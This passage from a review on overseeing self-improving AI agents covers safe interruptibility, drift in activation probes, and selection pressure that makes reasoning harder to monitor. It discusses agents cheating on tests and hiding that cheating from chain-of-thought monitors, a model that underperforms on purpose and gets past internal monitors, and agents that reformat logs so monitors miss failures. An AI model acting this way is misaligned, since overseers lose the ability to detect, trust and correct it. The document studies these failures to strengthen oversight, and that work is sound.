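At first, θ stays below 1 so that interruptions don't prevent the agent from exploring. It rises to 1 over time. The agent's own policy π is safely interruptible if it eventually performs as well as a policy that is optimal when no more interruptions occur. Formally, if V is the expected future reward from the point that the interrupted agent has reached, then

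V(optimal policy) − V(π) → 0.

In one of the paper's examples, an agent can earn a total of 2.0 on one route and 1.8 on another, with later rewards counting for less. If people interrupt it on the better route at least half the time, that route is worth at most 1.75 to an agent that expects the interruptions, so it will learn to avoid them by taking the other route. A safely interruptible agent must still learn that the first route is better.

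Whether it does depends on the learning rule. Q-learning keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of how good each action a is in each state s. After receiving a reward r and reaching a new state s′, it moves the estimate towards

r + γ × (the highest Q in s′),

where γ determines how much later rewards count. Sarsa, a similar rule, moves it towards

r + γ × (the Q of the action actually taken in s′).

Suppose the reward r is 0, the discount factor γ is 0.9, and the best action in the new state is worth 10, but a person forces the agent to take one worth 2. Q-learning still moves its estimate of the previous action's value towards 9, while Sarsa moves its estimate towards 1.8 and so learns to avoid the state where the interruption happened. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible in a finite environment if the agent keeps trying every action in every state. They also show that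 a simple modification makes Sarsa safely interruptible.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, adds that policy-gradient methods have Sarsa's problem, though a modification can sometimes fix it. These methods make actions that earned high rewards more likely, and many developers train language models this way. SEAL also learns from the rewards of self-edits the model actually wrote. If overseers regularly blocked one kind of self-edit and gave it no reward, the model could learn to avoid that kind even where it would be useful.

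The definition fits scaffold edits less well. An agent like Organon reads its history instead of storing a table of action values that a better learning rule could protect. If the history shows that a reviewer rejected three changes to the logging code, the agent might stop proposing such changes or put the next one in a different file. The mathematical guarantee is also about long-run behavior, but an Organon run contains few revisions.

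Selection creates another problem, even if no agent learns from the interventions. If a gate regularly misses one kind of harmful revision, versions with that revision will survive and produce descendants. After many generations, the lineage may accumulate many revisions that the gate can't detect. Orseau and Armstrong's result doesn't rule this out because it concerns learning within a single agent.

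An agent may even respond to an intervention that it only expects. In the Hugging Face attack, the agents tried to get around a check that apparently didn't exist. It is therefore hard to decide how much to tell an agent about a rejection. In semantic projection, the model sees exactly which tests its revision failed so that it can repair the revision. In the Self-Healing Harness, the agent can apparently read the replay cases, though it can't edit them, and Tayebati and colleagues assume that it won't try to cheat. It would be safer to show the agent some failed cases and keep others secret for the final decision.

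### Whether explanations help people make corrections

A test can show that a revision does harm, but repairing it requires knowing what to change. *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, a 2026 research agenda by Barez, proposes that experts in a field such as medicine should be able to question and correct a model without knowing how neural networks work.

In one example, a doctor asks which factors influenced a model's advice on surgery. A second model, trained to answer questions about the first model's activations, replies that the patient's hair colour played a part. The doctor says it shouldn't. An agent then chooses an intervention method and changes the first model's weights so that the second model answers "no" when asked whether hair colour influences the decision.

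That answer alone would be poor evidence of success. Hair colour could still influence the advice just as much, but training could have changed how it appears in the activations so that the second model no longer recognises it. Barez's plan therefore includes tests on varied patients, a search for side effects and a check for substitutes, such as using date of birth in place of age. He also expects corrections that change the components behind a behaviour to survive later training better than ordinary fine-tuning does. One reason to doubt this is that refusals returned in Glass and colleagues' models even though the weight edit was still there.

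Barez proposes judging explanations by whether experts catch more planted errors with them than without them, how quickly experts catch those errors, and how often they reject correct answers. Experts' satisfaction is a poor measure because they may call an explanation helpful when it wasn't. In the agenda, Barez argues for explanations but doesn't yet report any results to support the argument.

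Pando offers some controlled evidence, but the reader was a language model, GPT-5.1. True explanations helped it predict the small models' decisions, and false ones didn't. People might be more sceptical of false explanations than GPT-5.1, or easier to persuade.

To test whether explanations help people review self-improvements, researchers could give reviewers a mixture of sound and faulty revisions with their test results, and give half of the reviewers explanations as well. If explanations raised the share of faults caught from 60% to 75%, the experiment would need about 150 judgments of faulty revisions in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The reviewers should also try to repair the faults they find. If a revision only adds a rule or a tool, a reviewer who has seen it fail can reject it without an explanation, so an explanation would be worth the extra reading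 only if it led to better repairs.

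## Whether the tools keep working as the agent changes

A probe that catches 80% of the runs in which version 12 of a coding agent cheats on its tests might catch only 30% by version 20. The cause may be drift, meaning that training moved the model's activations for unrelated reasons and the probe no longer classifies them correctly. It may instead be selection pressure, meaning that the self-improvement loop discarded the versions the probe caught and kept those whose cheating it happened to miss. Refitting the probe often corrects drift, but if the loop keeps discarding the versions the probe catches, the refitted probe can lose accuracy too.

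### Old probes on new models

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two open models, then updated the models and measured how the same probes' AUC changed. AUC is the ranking measure also used for the web agent's probes. It fell by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of tests after quantization, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory. It fell that much in 43% of tests after training with a low-rank adapter, and in 54% after training an adapter on a quantized model. Across all updates, it fell that much in 57% of tests for probes that detect private information and in 8% for probes that detect requests a model should refuse.

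*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) reports more reassuring results. Tsatsos trained probes to detect harmful requests on four base models and applied them to eight successors. The direction separating harmful from harmless requests had rotated by 17° to 35°, but the AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on the main test. A probe's score, w·h + b, depends only on the component of the activation h along w, so activations can change a lot in other directions without affecting the score. The angle between two models' directions is therefore a poor guide to whether a probe still works.

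The two studies may disagree less than they seem to. Tsatsos used the same collection of prompts as Duan's most stable probe, so broad distinctions like the one those prompts test may survive training well. Duan suggests that training more easily displaces narrow distinctions, such as whether a text contains a phone number. A probe for "about to delete an error log" would also be narrow, but neither study tested anything like it.

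A probe can also keep a good AUC after its alarm threshold stops working as intended. Deployed probes raise an alarm when the score reaches a threshold. If an update adds the same amount to every score, the ranking and the AUC stay the same, but more harmless cases cross the threshold. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set thresholds to flag 1% of harmless prompts. In 11 of 18 comparisons between public models, the false-alarm rate at least doubled or fell by at least half after the update. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. No AUC changed by more than 0.006. After a different update, false alarms almost disappeared, but detection of harmful prompts also fell from 73.8% to 36.5%, so an overseer could easily mistake the drop in alarms for better behaviour.

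Sparse autoencoders transfer unevenly. Tsatsos cites work from 2024 in which a dictionary trained on the base version of Mistral-7B preserved 98.85% of the chat version's predictive performance, compared with 99.01% for a dictionary trained on the chat version itself. On a small Gemma model, the transfer worked poorly. In a 2026 study he cites, old features stayed relevant in the chat models but became active in different patterns, so their labels could be out of date. Researchers can apply one fixed dictionary to every version, as *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) does, and measure each feature's drift as

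drift = average activation in the last version − average activation in the first.

Using a fixed dictionary makes the versions comparable, but it can't represent a feature that arises later. *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (2024) instead builds a series of dictionaries across training. It found that the features' directions kept moving even after their meanings had stabilized.

Steering directions need their own test. Neither Duan nor Tsatsos checked whether adding an old direction still changes an updated model's behaviour.

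### Drift without any training

A direction can change its meaning while the weights stay the same. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found a direction in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 that separated true from false answers to yes-or-no questions. They then gave the model a scripted conversation in which it describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. Afterward, the direction still separated true from false answers to general questions, but it reversed for questions about chakras, so that false answers looked true. The model's accuracy on the chakra questions fell from 77.8% to 0%.

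Recognisably fictional stories had much weaker effects, which suggests that the role the model plays matters more than the subject. Steering could have opposite effects at different points in a conversation. Lampinen and colleagues tested only a few conversations, some extreme. A smaller version of Gemma changed little.

Still, agents have long contexts and often play roles, such as the reviewer of their own patch. A revision that only rewrites the role description could therefore change a probe's readings, much as a new list format weakened the web agent's probes.

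### What refitting needs

The probes in these update studies detect properties of a prompt. A harmful request stays harmful whichever model receives it, so researchers can reuse the old labels. But an overseer of a self-improving agent often wants to predict behaviour, and the new version may behave differently on the same task, so someone has to run the new version and label the results. Duan used up to 500 positive examples per probe. An agent that cheats in 1% of its runs would need about 50,000 runs to produce that many.

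The labels also have to come from an evaluator that the agent can't fool or edit. Otherwise the refitted probe learns to classify successful deception as honest work.

Duan also tested a repair that needs no labels. It runs the same prompts through both versions of the model and fits a map A that converts each new activation h into its old equivalent, so the old probe can score A·h. This repaired all 111 stale cases in one set of tests, though a case counted as repaired if its AUC exceeded 0.70 or it regained half of the AUC it had lost. Shire and Kim found that the alarm rate can still be wrong after such a repair. With one common way of fitting the map, the rate was too high or too low by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 of their cases.

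They could correct the alarm rate by scoring about 1,000 stored harmless prompts with the new model and choosing a new threshold that flags 1% of them. This works only if the agent can't write to the store. When the researchers corrupted 1% of the stored prompts, the new threshold caught at most 1.7% of harmful prompts.

Rechecking and repairing probes takes time between versions. If the self-improvement loop continues without these steps, the new version runs with an untested monitor. Duan also trained a model to predict which probes an update will damage, so that people can check those first. When only 30% of the probes could be rechecked, using this model to choose them caught up to 38 percentage points more of the failures than simpler selection methods did.

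### How selection can make an agent harder to read

The argument for selection pressure starts from the fact that an improvement process keeps what scores well. Reinforcement learning does this, and so, more loosely, does an archive from which stronger agents are more likely to be randomly drawn.

It also assumes that the decision trace affects the score. The effect is direct if a grader marks down bad reasoning or a gate rejects whatever a monitor flags. It can also be indirect. A length penalty rewards a model for leaving things out, and training on answers alone can alter the reasoning because the same weights produce both.

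Finally, versions of the agent must differ in how readable their traces are, and later versions must inherit those differences. If all these conditions hold, the process shapes the trace as well as the behaviour. The trace won't necessarily become less readable, since clear reasoning may help an agent solve tasks. The danger arises when misbehaviour is rewarded and hiding it reduces the penalty.

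Suppose 100 of 1,000 versions of an agent cheat, and the self-improvement loop discards the 80 that a monitor catches. Only 20 of the remaining 920 cheat, which looks like a success, but the monitor can't detect any of them. If cheating raises their scores so much that each leaves ten times as many descendants as an honest version, and the descendants inherit both the cheating and the ability to evade the monitor, about 18% of the next generation will cheat undetected.

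Baker and colleagues found in 2025 that training a model directly against a monitor of its chain of thought can teach it to keep misbehaving while making the misbehaviour less legible, according to the summary in *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026). *Monitorability Is Trainable* also cites later studies that found similar effects under indirect pressure. In one from 2026, training only on outputs produced obfuscated reasoning that carried over to unseen tasks. In another, documents describing a monitor and the threat of shutdown taught a model to conceal its reasoning, even though it was not rewarded for concealment.

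Anwar and colleagues then tried to reverse the damage. For each prompt x, their method samples several chains of thought z with their outputs o, and rewards each chain by

r = [log p(o | x, z) − log(average of p(o | x, z′) over all the sampled chains z′)] / length of o.

If a one-token output has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and an average probability of 0.3 over all the samples, r is log(0.8/0.3), or 0.98. If the reasoning would fit any output equally well, r is 0. A further constraint limits how much the outputs that follow a given text can change, which discourages private codes. The method uses no monitor, so the model has no particular one to evade.

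They tested this on a coding model trained to cheat while evading a monitor and on a customer-service model that had learned to hide product defects.

| Model | Misbehaviour before | Caught by monitor | Misbehaviour after | Caught by monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 86.3% | 1.4% | 26.6% | 37.4% |
| Customer service | 55.6% | 39.5% | 24.5% | 93.1% |

Undetected cheating by the coding model fell from about 85% of all its answers to about 17%. Much of the drop came from the model cheating less, not from it reasoning more openly about cheating. The researchers created these faults deliberately. They leave open whether the method repairs faults that arise naturally in stronger agents and whether the repair lasts through further training.

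### The case of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI tries to keep this pressure out of its own training by not penalising misaligned reasoning during reinforcement learning, according to an announcement reproduced in CommunityOne's *Accidental CoT Grading Analysis*. The company also disclosed that automated graders had accidentally graded the chain of thought in some training of released models. OpenAI found no clear evidence of damage, and Redwood Research mostly agreed with the analysis in an outside review.

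OpenAI's earlier results were encouraging. *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reported that reinforcement learning at the scale then in use did not appear to meaningfully reduce monitorability. In March 2026, *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* presented the models' weak control over their reasoning text as reassuring.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Forkast reports control scores of 60.9% for Astra and 16.1% for Sol. When testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could underperform on purpose without detection and sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI saw no sign of hidden messages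 inside ordinary text, and suggests that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests that instruct the model to evade monitors, and that Astra violated security and safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. That qualification is fair, but *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes a passage from the system card that also describes decreases on the company's standard monitorability tests.

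The safety overview doesn't give a cause for the decline. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes Astra as a looped transformer, a design that passes information through the same layers repeatedly. Such a model can do more successive steps before writing any text, which weakens the main reason for expecting hard reasoning to appear in the text. Several experts told Fortune that they worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further. Greater capability or training could also explain the decline, so Astra is weak evidence for selection pressure in particular. Whatever the cause, an agent may become harder for an overseer to read as soon as it switches to a newer model. OpenAI concludes that auditors need techniques beyond reading the chain of thought.

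### Whether to train on what the tools detect

Keeping the trace out of the reward removes the direct pressure. Some researchers would instead train on interpretability signals. A probe might distinguish an agent that solves a task properly from one that gets the same score by cheating, and training could then remove the tendency to cheat before it spreads through a lineage.

A simple reward illustrates the difficulty. Let R = S − p, where S is the task score and p is the probe's estimated probability that the agent cheated. Suppose an honest solution scores 0.5 with p = 0, so R is 0.5. Cheating scores 1.0 but raises p to 0.9, so R is 0.1 and training favours honesty. But if training finds a way to cheat with p = 0.1, R is 0.9, higher than in either other case. The dispute is largely about whether training finds honest solutions more easily than ways to cheat that keep p low.

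The evidence is mixed. In studies that Shire and Kim cite, researchers fine-tuned models to lower a probe's detection rate, and refitting the probe did not restore reliable detection. A model can also learn to evade monitors that were not used in its training. But under reinforcement learning, only probes that score each token separately were highly vulnerable, while probes that combine evidence from a whole text kept working. Anwar and colleagues' method made activations easier to read as a side effect. On one set of harmful requests, a probe's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on safe and on unsafe cases) rose from 71.4% to 80.2%.

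These results support experiments with internal signals in training, provided that people keep other tools for audit only. An audit tool stays independent only if developers rarely act on its findings. If it misses 20% of cheating versions, and developers replace each rejected version with another that also cheats, the chance that at least one of five passes is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. Using several tools helps if they fail for different reasons. Two tools that each miss 20% would together miss 4% if their errors were independent, but two probes trained on the same labels will probably share many errors.

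Self-improvement loops that don't change the weights, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine's, put much less pressure on the model's activations, but selection can still freely shape the agent's logs and prompts.

### When the agent changes its own records

An agent may also break a monitor by tidying its logs or memory. Suppose version 15 shortens its logs by replacing the line "ERROR: test failed" with a numeric code. A person who knows the codes can still read the logs, but a monitor that searches for the word "ERROR" now reports no failures, and the next review rates version 15 as the most reliable so far. A new memory format could similarly remove the links between a note and the run that produced it.

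Forbidding every change to the agent's working format would block useful improvements. The agent can use any format if the loop keeps its own log of the raw model calls, tool results and file changes, and protects that log, the evaluator, the permissions and copies of earlier versions.

People also need a fixed set of recorded runs with known answers. Before adopting the new format, they could convert 20 runs with known failures and check that the monitor still finds all 20. They will need to add cases as the agent gains abilities, but they should keep the old cases and run the new ones on earlier versions too. OpenAI did this with its monitorability tests, adding results from the full set to the system cards of four earlier models. Without results from earlier versions, nobody could tell whether a lower score came from a less readable model or a harder test.
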